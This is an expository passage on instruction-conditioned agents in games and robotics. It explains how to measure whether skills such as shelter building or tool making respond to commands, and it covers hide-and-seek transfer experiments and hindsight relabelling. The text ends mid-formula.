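# Instruction-conditioned agents and the gap between skills shown spontaneously and skills performed on command

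## What it means for an agent to do something on command

An instruction-conditioned agent is a program that acts in a game, a simulator or a robot's body, and chooses its actions based on a stated instruction or goal as well as what it observes. For example, a user types "chop down the tree", and the program presses the keys or moves the robot's arm. Many agents take no instruction or goal as input. Their developers train them to win a game or to imitate recorded players, and the agents build shelters or gather wood without being told to.

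A spontaneous skill is a behaviour that an agent produces without a request, while a commanded skill is one that it produces because of a request. An agent that has one often lacks the other. For example, an agent may chop trees in most episodes but chop no more trees than usual when the instruction reads "chop a tree".

### Policies, rewards and recorded play

At each step an agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in situation s, and in current systems is usually a neural network. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of situations and actions in a whole episode. A reward is a number that scores a step, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy through experience to increase the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). None of this requires an instruction,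 and any behaviour that raises that sum can become part of the policy, whether or not the developers have a name for it.

Behavioural cloning uses no reward. Developers record a demonstrator, usually a person, and train the policy by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) likens the basic form of this to averaging the demonstrated actions in each situation. If half the players who met a tree chopped it and half walked past, a cloned policy that outputs probabilities will reproduce roughly that split. The policy has no input that tells it which of the two a user wants.

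To let an agent take commands, developers add a second input and train a conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), where g is a goal or an instruction. It may be a sentence, a picture of the desired result, a video clip or a position on a map. Murphy notes that such a policy is sometimes called a "universal policy", since one network handles many goals. Under reinforcement learning, the reward now also depends on g, and in the simplest version it is 1 when the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. Under behavioural cloning, a person or an automated process has to label each stretch of recorded play with a g.

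### Overall behaviour and behaviour under one instruction

People who play a game are usually trying to do something, even if they never say what. *Optimus-2* (2025), which presents an agent for the block-building game Minecraft, makes this the reason for adding a goal input: recorded trajectories typically arise under explicit or implicit goals. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, give an example. A player stands on grassland with an axe, facing a tree. In some videos the player goes straight to the tree and chops it, and in others the player walks round it to explore. Anyone who wants to predict the next frames needs to know which goal the player is pursuing and how the game responds to each action. The goal is hidden, so the prediction has to add up the possibilities:

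p(τ) = Σ p(g) p(τ | g)

The left side is the agent's overall behaviour, the probability of each trajectory when nobody specifies a goal. On the right, p(g) is how often goal g is in play, and p(τ | g) is the behaviour under that one goal. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* (2021) writes out the second factor, which in the notation used here is

p(τ | g) = p(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, g) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

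with the product running over the steps t of the episode. The goal appears in one place only, inside the policy. The starting situation and the way the world responds to an action do not depend on it. So if the policy gives the same probabilities for every g, then p(τ | g) equals p(τ), and a user can type anything at all without changing what happens.

The sum also explains how a behaviour can be common overall without depending on the command. The overall frequency of a behaviour X, such as gathering wood, is P(X) = Σ p(g) P(X | g). Suppose it is 60%. One agent might gather wood in 60% of episodes whatever the instruction. Another might gather wood whenever that is its goal and never otherwise, and have that goal in 60% of episodes. Someone who only watches cannot tell these two agents apart. A watcher can also underestimate an agent's skill at a rare behaviour. If a goal is in play in 1%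 of episodes and the agent reaches it nine times out of ten, the behaviour makes up less than 1% of what the watcher sees, who may well conclude that the agent can't do it.

A policy cloned without a goal input averages over the intentions behind its demonstrations, as *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes. The paper adds an input for the intention, so that a particular value selects a particular skill. The weights in this average can change during an episode. Cai and colleagues, for example, let the probability of each goal depend on the frames so far. A player who has walked up to a tree with an axe is by then more likely to be chopping than exploring. This is one reason a policy with no goal input can still complete a task and look as if it had been told to do it.

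### The instruction effect

To find out whether a behaviour is under command, one has to vary the command. The instruction effect is how often the agent does X when told to do X, minus how often it does X when told something else or nothing:

instruction effect of X = P(X | told to do X) − P(X | told something else, or nothing)

Suppose a tester runs an agent for 100 episodes with no instruction, 100 with an instruction to gather wood, and 100 with an instruction to dig dirt. The agent gathers wood in 60 episodes unasked and in 62 when asked, an effect of 2 percentage points. It digs dirt in 5 episodes unasked and in 40 when asked, an effect of 35 points. Digging dirt is therefore largely under command, while gathering wood barely is, even though the agent gathers wood more often and fails to dig dirt in most of the episodes where it is asked to. The standard error of each difference is 5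 to 7 points, so the effect for wood could easily be due to chance, but the effect for dirt could not.

If an agent gathers wood in 95 of 100 episodes without being told to, an instruction to gather wood can add at most 5 episodes, so a small increase is weak evidence of whether the agent follows instructions. Testers can learn more by asking it for something else. If it gathers wood in only 20 of 100 episodes when told to dig dirt, the instructions do affect its behaviour, and gathering wood is just its default. This default is the agent's behavioural prior, meaning what it tends to do in a situation regardless of what it is told. Language conditionality is a broader term for the degree to which an agent's behaviour depends on the words it receives.

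Robotics research has produced something close to the invented agent. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. One version was trained normally and the other with the instruction masked. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the normal version succeeded 47.8% of the time and the masked version 44.6%. Both were also tested on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In three of its four parts, each scene goes with a single task, and the masked version scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0%, against 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the normal one. In the fourth part, the same bowls, stove and drawer go with several tasks, and the masked version scored only 9.8%, against 97.4% for the normal one. These results compare two separately trained models,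 whereas the instruction effect compares one agent with itself. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) made the same sort of no-language comparison with a game-playing agent.

The model with language could use its instructions very well, then, and on most of these tasks it hardly needed them. Lian and colleagues trace this to how people collect robot data: an operator sets up a scene and performs one task in it over and over, so that a cabinet in view all but implies "open the cabinet". They put a bound on the consequences. Write v for the view, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action:

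I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the view is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is, given the view. If the instruction can be predicted almost perfectly from the view, the right side is close to zero, so the left side must be too. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) concludes that on such data, a policy that uses only the view has almost as low a loss as one that also uses the words, and it is the simpler solution. Training on it therefore does very little to make a network learn what the words mean.

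### Four ways a command can fail although the skill exists

The clearest case is an agent with no input for instructions, such as VPT, a Minecraft agent that OpenAI trained by behavioural cloning. Cai and colleagues had to add new layers to VPT's architecture before it could take a goal. Because such an agent cannot receive instructions, the instruction effect is zero for every behaviour, however skilled the agent is. Watching it play is the only way to learn what it can do.

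An agent may also have the input and the behaviour, but no training that tied them together. Players dig holes in many recordings, but if none of those recordings comes with the words "dig a hole" or anything like them, the agent can't learn from them to dig when given those words. Such gaps are hard to avoid because recordings with matching text are, according to Cai and colleagues, prohibitively expensive to make at the scale and level of detail required. Hindsight relabelling produces pairs more cheaply by treating what the agent happened to achieve as if it had been the goal. A tester can suspect a missing pairing when the agent shows the behaviour in response to a different phrase or a different kind of goal, such as a video clip, but not in response to the words in question.

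Other agents have learned to link instructions to behaviours, but their behavioural prior outweighs that link. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) found that their Minecraft agent often did what it would have done without a goal. They countered this with classifier-free guidance, which pushes action choices toward those that the instruction makes more likely. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the conflict with Bayes' rule. The probability of an action given the view and the instruction is proportional to how likely the action is given the view alone, multiplied by how well it fits the instruction. Suppose an old, well-practised task is 20 times as likely as a new one given the view alone, and the new task fits the instruction 5 times as well. The instruction then raises the probability of the new task from about 5% to 20%, but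 the agent still does the old task four times out of five.

Fang and colleagues tested models on LIBERO-CF, a test set that puts new but feasible instructions into familiar LIBERO scenes. The best of the three models in their main comparison, π0.5, carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and the old training task in 60.9%. For one group of these tasks, they then removed the old task's object from the scene and left the instructions unchanged. Average success across the three models doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the share of attempts in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Part of the gain may come from a less cluttered table, and most attempts still failed. But the models received no further training, so they must already have had a good deal of the skill that they were not showing.

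Finally, a skill may work only in the situation where the agent learned it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) names covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets later, as a primary obstacle to relying on cloned policies. Lian and colleagues trained a model without language on two large collections of real robot recordings. It fitted them reasonably well, with an error of 0.13 against 0.08 for the version with language, but its success rate was close to zero in a simulator that looked different. They take this to mean that the model had tied its movements to incidental features such as lighting and background. The standard version with language reached 55.2% on the same benchmark, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean, since a model without instructions also has less information to use in an unfamiliar scene. A tester can check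 whether a skill is tied to its situation by repeating the command in the original setting.

None of these cases is the same as lacking the skill. An agent lacks a skill when it does not produce the behaviour in any setting, with any instruction or with none. One clear occurrence, requested or not, shows that the agent has the skill, unless it was a lucky accident. A long run of failures never quite proves that the skill is absent, because the tester may not have found the right wording or setting. The instruction effect should therefore always be reported with the asked and unasked rates, since only those rates distinguish an agent that can't do something from one that can but does not respond to the instruction. If the invented agent smelts iron in 0 episodes unasked and 0 when asked, the effect is zero, but it is also zero for an agent that gathers wood 60 times either way.

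### New wording, new combinations, new environments

The requests discussed so far are ones an agent might have met in training. To test an agent on requests it has not met, developers keep some instructions, tasks or whole environments out of training. This material is called "held-out", but "unseen" can mean quite different things.

New wording means a familiar request in unfamiliar words. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sort the changes a robot may face by whether they alter the view, the instruction, the required behaviour, or several of these. Going from "pick up the carrot" to "pick up carrot" alters only the instruction, so the old movement is still correct. Going from "pick carrot" to "pick knife", with both on the table, also alters the required behaviour. The two changes in wording are about the same size,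 but an agent that ignores nouns could still pass the first test.

Compositional generalization is success at a new combination of parts that each occurred in training. For example, an agent that has stacked red blocks and moved green ones might have to stack green ones. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, tests this separately with 20 tasks for one arm and 15 for two. These tasks combine familiar subtasks in new ways; some use new pairs of objects, and others chain two pick-and-place steps. Other test sets cover changed positions, new examples of familiar kinds of object, and kinds of object absent from training. Showing that a combination is new requires checking carefully that the training data included each part but not the combination itself.

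A new environment changes the surroundings and possibly the rules, such as in another house, another game, or a world with different physics. Murphy distinguishes adapting to a new environment from the easier task of handling new situations within the same one. An agent can understand a request perfectly well in the old environment and still fail in the new one because its movements no longer have the same effects.

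Real tests often change several things at once. A game the agent has never played has unfamiliar names, visuals and controls, so a low score could be due to any of them. Gao and colleagues therefore change only one thing at a time. They would not count a change from "pick up plate" to "push the cup", because it replaces both the verb and the noun.

### Asking as a test of ability

Judging an agent only by what it does on command can lead a tester to overestimate how well it follows instructions or underestimate what it can physically do. OpenVLA-OFT, another of the models that Fang and colleagues tested, completed 97.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks with instructions and 69.1% with the instructions deleted. Given new instructions in the same scenes, some involving unfamiliar objects, it completed 0.4%, and in 78.6% of attempts it performed the old task instead. A tester who saw only the 97.1%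 would conclude that the model follows instructions very well, while one who saw only the 0.4% might conclude that it can hardly move an object, even though it was moving the wrong objects in most attempts. An agent that fails a request may still do the same thing unasked. The simplest safeguard is to run the same scene several times, with different instructions and once with none, and to record what the agent did each time as well as whether it did what the tester asked.

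## Hide-and-seek agents: skills with no way to ask for them

That safeguard needs an agent that accepts instructions, and the agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in 2019 accept none. Bowen Baker and colleagues described them in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. (An autocurriculum is a series of increasingly hard problems that arises because competing agents keep improving.) The agents learned to build shelters without being told to or rewarded for building itself. When Baker and colleagues then gave the trained agents a shelter-building task outside the game, the agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch.

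### The game and its reward

Two teams of one to three agents play in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), a game lasts 240 moves, and the seekers cannot move during the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. OpenAI gives each agent data, rather than images, about only the objects and other agents in its line of sight.

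The reward goes to the whole team. At each step after the preparation phase it is

r(hiders) = +1 if every hider is out of sight, −1 if a seeker sees any of them

r(seekers) = −r(hiders)

Both teams get zero reward during the preparation phase, and agents are penalized for straying too far outside the play area. Agents get no reward for touching a box or climbing a ramp. A hider that drags boxes into place during the preparation phase earns nothing at the time. But each of the remaining 144 moves is worth +1 or −1, so a shelter that holds until the end can change the total from −144 to +144. The policy learns to build because reinforcement learning gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

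The agents trained by self-play, which means they played against copies of themselves. In the main experiments, one network controlled every agent on both teams, with separate observations and memory for each agent. Whether an agent builds a shelter or breaks into one therefore depends on what it observes, including which team it is on.

### Six stages of strategy

At first the seekers chase and the hiders run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders start to push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside. After another 75 million games, the seekers learn to push a ramp up to the shelter and climb in. About 10 million games later, the hiders learn to defend against this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking them there.

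Baker and colleagues thought that this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it is off the ground, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on takes the box with it. In the sixth stage, at 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine, the hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can use them.

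Like VPT's skills, all of these are spontaneous and have an instruction effect of zero. Someone who wants a shelter can't ask for one and can only start a game of hide-and-seek and see whether the hiders build it.

Progress was also hard to measure. If both teams improve at the same rate, the average reward doesn't change. OpenAI points out that measuring the total distance the boxes move doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show where they went. The researchers therefore proposed testing specific abilities outside the game.

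### Five tasks outside the game

Baker and colleagues used transfer, which means giving a trained network a new task with a new reward and training it further, a step called fine-tuning. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with two other groups. One group started from random weights. The other had trained on count-based exploration, a form of artificial curiosity in which the agent counts its visits to each state and gets more reward for reaching rarely visited ones. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the weights in the network's last layer with random ones. They ran most of the comparisons with three random seeds.

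Object Counting tests memory. The agent cannot move and watches six boxes slide left or right until a wall hides them. It then has to report how many went each way. For this task the researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier that reads its memory. The hide-and-seek network did slightly worse than the one pretrained by curiosity.

Two more tasks combine memory with movement. In Lock and Return, the agent searches six rooms for a single box, locks it and returns to its starting point. Sequential Lock has four boxes in three rooms without doors. The agent must lock the boxes in a particular order, which it can only discover by trying, and it needs ramps to get from room to room. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on both tasks. They were also slightly ahead on Construction From Blueprint, where the agent has eight boxes in an open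 room and must put one on each of up to four marked spots. The researchers used six seeds for that task because its training varied more.

In the fifth task, Shelter Construction, the agent must build a shelter around a fixed cylinder using three long boxes and five cubic ones. Hiders had fetched boxes, including long ones, and closed them into a barrier in a very similar way for hundreds of millions of games. But the hide-and-seek agents only reached the same final reward as agents that started from random weights, and took slightly longer to do so.

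The gap is small, and with three seeds it may be noise. The lack of a large advantage is harder to dismiss, since anyone who had watched the hiders build would have expected one. Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the network saved at different stages of training on the game. Later copies did better on the navigation tasks, which suggests that memory had improved during training. Performance on the two building tasks was unrelated to the stage, so learning to build shelters in the game gave the network no visible benefit on those tasks.

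OpenAI's researchers knew from watching the agent play that it had the "latent skill" to move objects precisely and build a shelter, but even after a small amount of further training, it could not use that skill in other contexts.

### Why the skill did not carry over

The researchers attribute this to the agents' representations of their skills being entangled and difficult to fine-tune. The network may have learned something like "as a hider, with the seekers still frozen and a teammate at the other door, drag the nearest long box across this door and lock it", without ever learning "enclose this thing with boxes" as a separate behaviour. Changing the target from a doorway to a cylinder would then mean changing weights that also handle the teammate, the door and the timing.

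Baker and colleagues conjecture that on the other tasks where the hide-and-seek agents did better, they had probably reused features, such as a sense of where objects are. Doing better on Shelter Construction would have required reusing a skill, which they suggest is harder. This is plausible but doesn't fit Sequential Lock very well. That task requires ramps, and the seekers had learned to use ramps to get over walls. Some of the advantage there may have come from that skill, and the learning curves can't separate its effect from that of reused features.

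A change of reward could also have caused the trouble, but it is not enough to prevent transfer, since all five tasks replaced the hide-and-seek objective and the agents still gained something on three of them. A new reward might matter more when an old habit competes with the new task. Hiders build shelters around themselves, often using a wall, whereas the cylinder they now have to enclose may be somewhere else. An agent with random weights has no such habit to unlearn, so the trained agents would start slowly and finish level with it, just as they would if entanglement were the cause. Watching the first attempts would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that keeps walling itself in has kept the skill and is applying it to the wrong object.

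Changes to the network's inputs are a weaker candidate, because the tests used the same observation format, the same actions and largely the same kinds of object as the game, although hide-and-seek had no cylinder to enclose. The change to its output is a stronger one. The last layer turns the network's internal state into a choice of whether to push, grab or lock, and the researchers had replaced its weights with random ones. Even a perfect shelter builder would act erratically at first after that. The reset can't be the whole explanation, because it also preceded the tasks on which the hide-and-seek agents came out ahead. But it would do more damage on tasks that depend on a practised sequence of actions than on tasks that depend on knowing where things are. Baker and colleagues attribute this same pattern to entanglement. Repeating the experiment with the old last layer left in place would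 show how much of the problem the reset caused.

Hiders also learned to build in games where seekers were about to come after them, whereas the Shelter Construction room contains one agent and no seekers. The same network plays both sides, so something in its observations has to trigger building, and the sight of a seeker or a teammate may be part of that trigger. If so, the agent could still have the skill and lack only the trigger. The result on Construction From Blueprint counts somewhat against this, because that room has no opponents either. However, putting one box on a marked spot is much simpler than building a shelter, and may not need the same trigger. The easiest check, which requires no training, is to remove the seekers from ordinary games and count how many shelters the hiders still build.

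Entanglement is therefore a reasonable reading, but other explanations also fit the experiment. It also overlaps with the last alternative, since a skill that works only when opponents are present is entangled with them. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was not clear whether the agents organised their knowledge in a humanlike way. In the same article, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to prepare them for situations they have never experienced. On Shelter Construction, at least, the agents seem much more fitted to one niche.

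### What fine-tuning can show about a hidden skill

Fine-tuning teaches the agent while it tests it, and this limits what the result can mean. Write J₁(n) for the score of the pretrained agent after n episodes of fine-tuning, and J₀(n) for the score of an agent that started from random weights. The advantage from pretraining is

Δ(n) = J₁(n) − J₀(n)

At n = 0 the agent has had no training on the new task, so J₁(0) is the best evidence of what it could already do. But resetting the last layer makes that score almost useless in this experiment. As n grows, the score increasingly reflects what the agent has just learned. On Shelter Construction, Δ was slightly negative for part of the training and about zero at the end.

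A positive Δ shows that something in the old weights is useful, but it may not be the skill in question. Suppose a new agent needs 10 million episodes to master the shelter task, and two pretrained agents each need 5 million. The pretrained agents' learning curves could be identical even if one had built shelters all along and only had to learn when to do it, while the other had never built one but was good at pushing boxes.

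A Δ of zero does not prove that the skill is absent, and the hiders are a counterexample. A high final score is the weakest evidence of the skill, since agents that started from random weights reached it too. Object Counting avoids some of these problems because the network is frozen, so training can only draw on what is already in the agent's memory. But it shows only whether the agent retains some information, and testing for shelter building requires observing the agent's actions.

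Fine-tuning produces a separate version of the network for each task, so it also doesn't turn a spontaneous skill into one performed on command. The version trained on the cylinder task builds around cylinders because that earned it reward, and a user still can't ask it to follow a blueprint instead. DeepMind's XLand agents, by contrast, received as input a goal that varied during training. Δ can't be used to measure the instruction effect either, because it compares two agents whose weights are both changing.

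### Hide-and-seek with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game, but with agents that can read instructions. The agents are based on GPT-6 Astra, a large pretrained model from OpenAI. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. The agents see first-person images, which a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry, and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its own programs and images and adds short notes, which may contain code, to a "playbook". The agents receive these notes in the next round, so their experience accumulates as text.

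The hiders were making shelters out of panels by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers were using a ramp to get over walls by round 10 (within 50 games). In 2019, these milestones took about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn against treating the ratio as a measure of efficiency. Their model already had abstract knowledge of objects, tools and geometry, and mainly had to learn to apply it through the images and programs, whereas the 2019 agents began with random weights. The older agents did, however, have the advantage of receiving exact data about objects. The newer model's training data may well have included descriptions of the original experiment. The new milestones also come from one recorded run, which shows that the agents can do these things but gives little evidence of how often they do.

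In the general procedure that Chi and colleagues describe, a task file gives the agent its goal, the available actions and the limits, but no solution. They print the files for four other worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so it is unclear whether the hiders had any hint about shelters. If they had none, they again built unasked, in pursuit of another goal. The experiment did not vary the request, so it did not measure an instruction effect for building. A tester could measure one by adding a request for a shelter around a particular object to the task file, and comparing the results with and without it.

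## Relabelling what an agent did by chance as an instruction

OpenAI's hiders built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, but nothing in their training linked those shelters to a request for one. Hindsight relabelling adds such links after a run ends. When an agent aims for one goal but achieves another, the training program stores the run a second time, with the achieved goal in place of the original. The second record is a correct example of how to carry out a request for the achieved goal, even though nobody made that request during the run.

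### One failed run, two records

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for agents that receive a goal as input and are rewarded only for reaching it. In the paper's example, the agent starts with a random row of n bits and has n moves to turn it into a random target row, flipping one bit per move. It receives a reward of −1 for every step until the row matches the target.

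An agent that ignores the target sees at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible rows in an episode, so its chance of hitting the target is at most (n + 1)/2ⁿ. This bound is about 1 in 585 with 13 bits and about 1 in 22 trillion with 50 bits. At 50 bits the agent will in practice receive −1 at every step of every episode, so it has nothing to learn from.

Take a row of four bits that starts at 0000, with 1110 as the target. Suppose the agent flips the fourth bit, the second, the fourth again and then the first. The row goes through 0001, 0101 and 0100 and ends at 1100. The agent has failed, and the training program now does the following:

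1. It stores the four steps with the original goal, 1110, and a reward of −1 for each.
2. It looks up a goal that the run did achieve. In the simplest version this is the final row, 1100.
3. It stores the same four steps again with 1100 as the goal and recomputes the rewards. If each step is scored by the row it produces, the first three rewards stay at −1 and the last becomes 0.
4. It trains the network on a random mixture of both kinds of record.

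The second record is legitimate because flipping the first bit of 0100 gives 1100 whatever the agent was aiming at. The learning algorithm does have to be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a network that estimates Q(s, a, g), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s with goal g. Training moves each estimate towards

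r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The relabelled run first raises the estimate for its last flip, and the estimates for earlier rows then build on that one.

The value estimates also deal with the wasted moves. The agent flipped the fourth bit and flipped it back, and a policy cloned from the relabelled run would copy that detour. The value estimates subtract 1 for each extra move, so a shorter route scores higher once the agent has tried every step of it, even if in different runs (a simple case of stitching).

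With relabelling, the agent easily solved rows of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. It can have seen only a tiny fraction of the 2⁵⁰ possible targets in training, so it must also have learned to reach targets it had never been given or reached by accident.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a spot on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of the three tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, like the one in the hide-and-seek comparison, helped a little with the puck but not with the other two. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. The best version gave each step four or eight substitute goals, taken from later states in the same run. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the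 records still had their original goals. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, similarly found that AlphaZero, an agent that plans by searching ahead, struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples and became less stable with too many.

### Relabelled instructions in Crafter

A row of bits or the position of a box can serve directly as a goal. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) extended the method to short instructions in words. The agent, also called AMAGO, plays Crafter, a two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft that generates a new world for every episode. The player gathers food and materials, makes tools and avoids enemies. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and normally rewards each one the first time it occurs in an episode. An agent trained on that reward learns many skills but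 has no way to receive a request for a particular one.

Grigsby and colleagues therefore gave the agent a random instruction of one to five goals, each a phrase such as "make stone pickaxe", and rewarded it only for completing the next goal on the list. They saw that, with only 22 skills to choose from, an agent could ignore its instruction and still satisfy many requests by cycling through everything it knows. So they added goals for travelling to points spaced five units apart across the map, such as "travel to (60, 15)", and in an expanded version also goals for placing a block at particular coordinates. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps, so an agent that ignored its instruction would find it very hard to visit every point and place a block at every location in time.

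The training program relabels whole instructions. It uses simple rules to check every goal in the vocabulary at every step, and so records what the agent achieved and when. Suppose the instruction is "collect wood, make stone pickaxe, travel to (50, 50)", and the agent collects a sapling, collects wood, drinks some water and is then killed by a zombie. It has completed n = 1 of k = 3 goals. The program draws a random number h between 0 and k − n and inserts that many of the agent's other achievements into the instruction, in the order in which they happened. With h = 2, the new instruction is "collect sapling, collect wood, collect drink", and the total reward is 3 instead of 1. With a smaller h, the run still counts as a partial failure. The program also favours rare achievements, so that common ones such as drinking do not crowd out the first piece of stone the agent ever collects.

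The table compares three versions of the agent on single goals. The agent in the first column gets Crafter's normal reward and no instruction, and the agents in the other two are told to achieve the goal.

| Goal | No instruction, rewarded for every achievement | Instructed, trained without relabelling | Instructed, trained with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
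| Collect drink | 93.3% | 79.2% | 99.9% |
| Wake up | 95.8% | 4.5% | 99.9% |
| Eat cow | 81.1% | 15.2% | 96.6% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 99.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Collect stone | 97.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 86.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| Collect coal | 69.5% | 0.0% | 90.1% |

Without relabelling, the agent learned the things that happen easily and none of the later steps in tool-making. Relabelling single goals would not have been enough. When Grigsby and colleagues restricted training to one goal at a time, the agent still made wood pickaxes 99.5% of the time, but its success with stone pickaxes fell to zero. They attribute this to the fact that a random list of goals sometimes works as a plan. An agent that has mastered wood, tables and wood pickaxes will sometimes get an instruction that combines them, and following it leaves the agent next to stone with the right tool in hand.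 A little random exploration then produces something new, which relabelling turns into an instruction. This worked only when the agent could see the whole list in advance. With the later goals hidden, success at collecting stone also fell to zero.

### A request the agent had never received

The "wake up" row is the most informative in the table, because Grigsby and colleagues had removed that goal from the generator of training instructions. The agent still slept and woke during ordinary play, so relabelling produced records with "wake up" as the goal. When told to wake up in a test, the agent did so 99.9% of the time. The version without relabelling had never received those words in any form and succeeded 4.5% of the time, which Grigsby and colleagues attribute to chance, since the agent chooses its actions partly at random.

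Relabelling therefore turned a behaviour that nobody had requested into one the agent reliably produced when tested. However, the 95.4-point gap is between two agents. The effect of the instruction itself is unknown, because Grigsby and colleagues do not report how often the relabelled agent wakes up when told to do something else. The agent without instructions woke up in 95.8% of its episodes, so an agent that slept and woke every time, whatever its instruction, could also score close to 100%.

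The rest of the evidence makes that reading unlikely for the agent as a whole. Across all randomly generated instructions, travel included, it scored 62.1%, which would be hard to reach by cycling through habits. Grigsby and colleagues also tried "travel to (10, 10), place stone, travel to (50, 50), place stone", which is unrelated to the game's usual progression. They report that even when the agent failed, it did not waste time on unrelated objectives, though this is an impression from watching it rather than a count. Counting how often the agent wakes up when told to collect wood would show whether the reading is right for this one skill.

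Whether the agent collected iron depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. No instructed version ever collected iron when told only to "collect iron". The expanded version, whose training included goals for getting close to rare resources, also scored 0.0% on that instruction, but it found iron nearly 40% of the time when the instruction included the previous step, as in "make stone pickaxe, collect iron".

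### When the goal is a sentence

In Crafter, a rule can be used to check whether the player has collected coal. No such rule exists for most of what people might ask of a robot in a kitchen, and one image can match many instructions. For example, an agent holding a banana has carried out both "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow". A person or a model therefore has to watch the run and describe it. People can label their own play afterwards, as players did for DeepMind's SIMA. A cheaper option is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet that can answer questions about a picture.

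In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) tested this in a simulated house. They first trained an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of people, after deleting every episode that mentioned any of ten objects, such as a plane, a racket or a pear. The agent could lift things but did not know these names. When told to lift one of the ten, it succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with about 10% for picking at random. The researchers then ran it about 10,000 times with the instruction "Lift an object", and showed the last image of each run to Flamingo, a vision-language model, with the question "What is this object?" They put "Lift a" in front of each answer to make a new instruction for that run, then retrained the agent on the relabelled runs.

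Success rose to 64.4%. The agent lifts one object per episode, so the other 35.6% of episodes were spread over nine wrong objects. If the test used all ten names equally often, the agent lifted a given object, on average, at most about 4% of the time when told to lift a different one. The average instruction effect is therefore at least 60 points, and the agent acquired it without learning any new movement. When correct labels from the simulator replaced Flamingo's, success reached 97.9%, so nearly all of the remaining failures came from the labels.

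The words an agent learns depend on what the labeller is asked. Sumers and colleagues had Flamingo label the same set of runs twice, in a room with five objects in five colours, asking first for the object's name and then for its colour. Agents trained on the name labels succeeded 83.0% of the time, and those trained on the colour labels succeeded 80.6% of the time. Asking whether an object was food or a toy worked less well at first, because Flamingo identified the rendered carrots and lemons as toy food.

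Wrong labels did more harm than uninformative ones. Only 54.7% of Flamingo's original answers contained the object's proper name. Given 32 example images with answers, it got 77.2% right, yet the agent trained on these better labels did worse, with a success rate of 52.9%. The examples had pushed Flamingo to answer with one of the ten names even when its confidence was low. Labelling a lifted chair "a piece of furniture" does little harm because those words never come up in the test, but labelling it "table" teaches the agent to lift chairs when asked for tables. When Sumers and colleagues discarded the half of the labels from the 32-example prompt in which Flamingo had the least confidence, the success rate rose to 78.6%.

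### Relabelling while a robot practises

Sumers and colleagues relabelled one batch of runs and trained on it afterwards. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, put the labeller inside the training loop of a vision-language-action model that is still failing at its task. They built on a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The robot makes a group of attempts at one instruction, usually eight, and each attempt gets a reward R of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt,

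Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a small constant)

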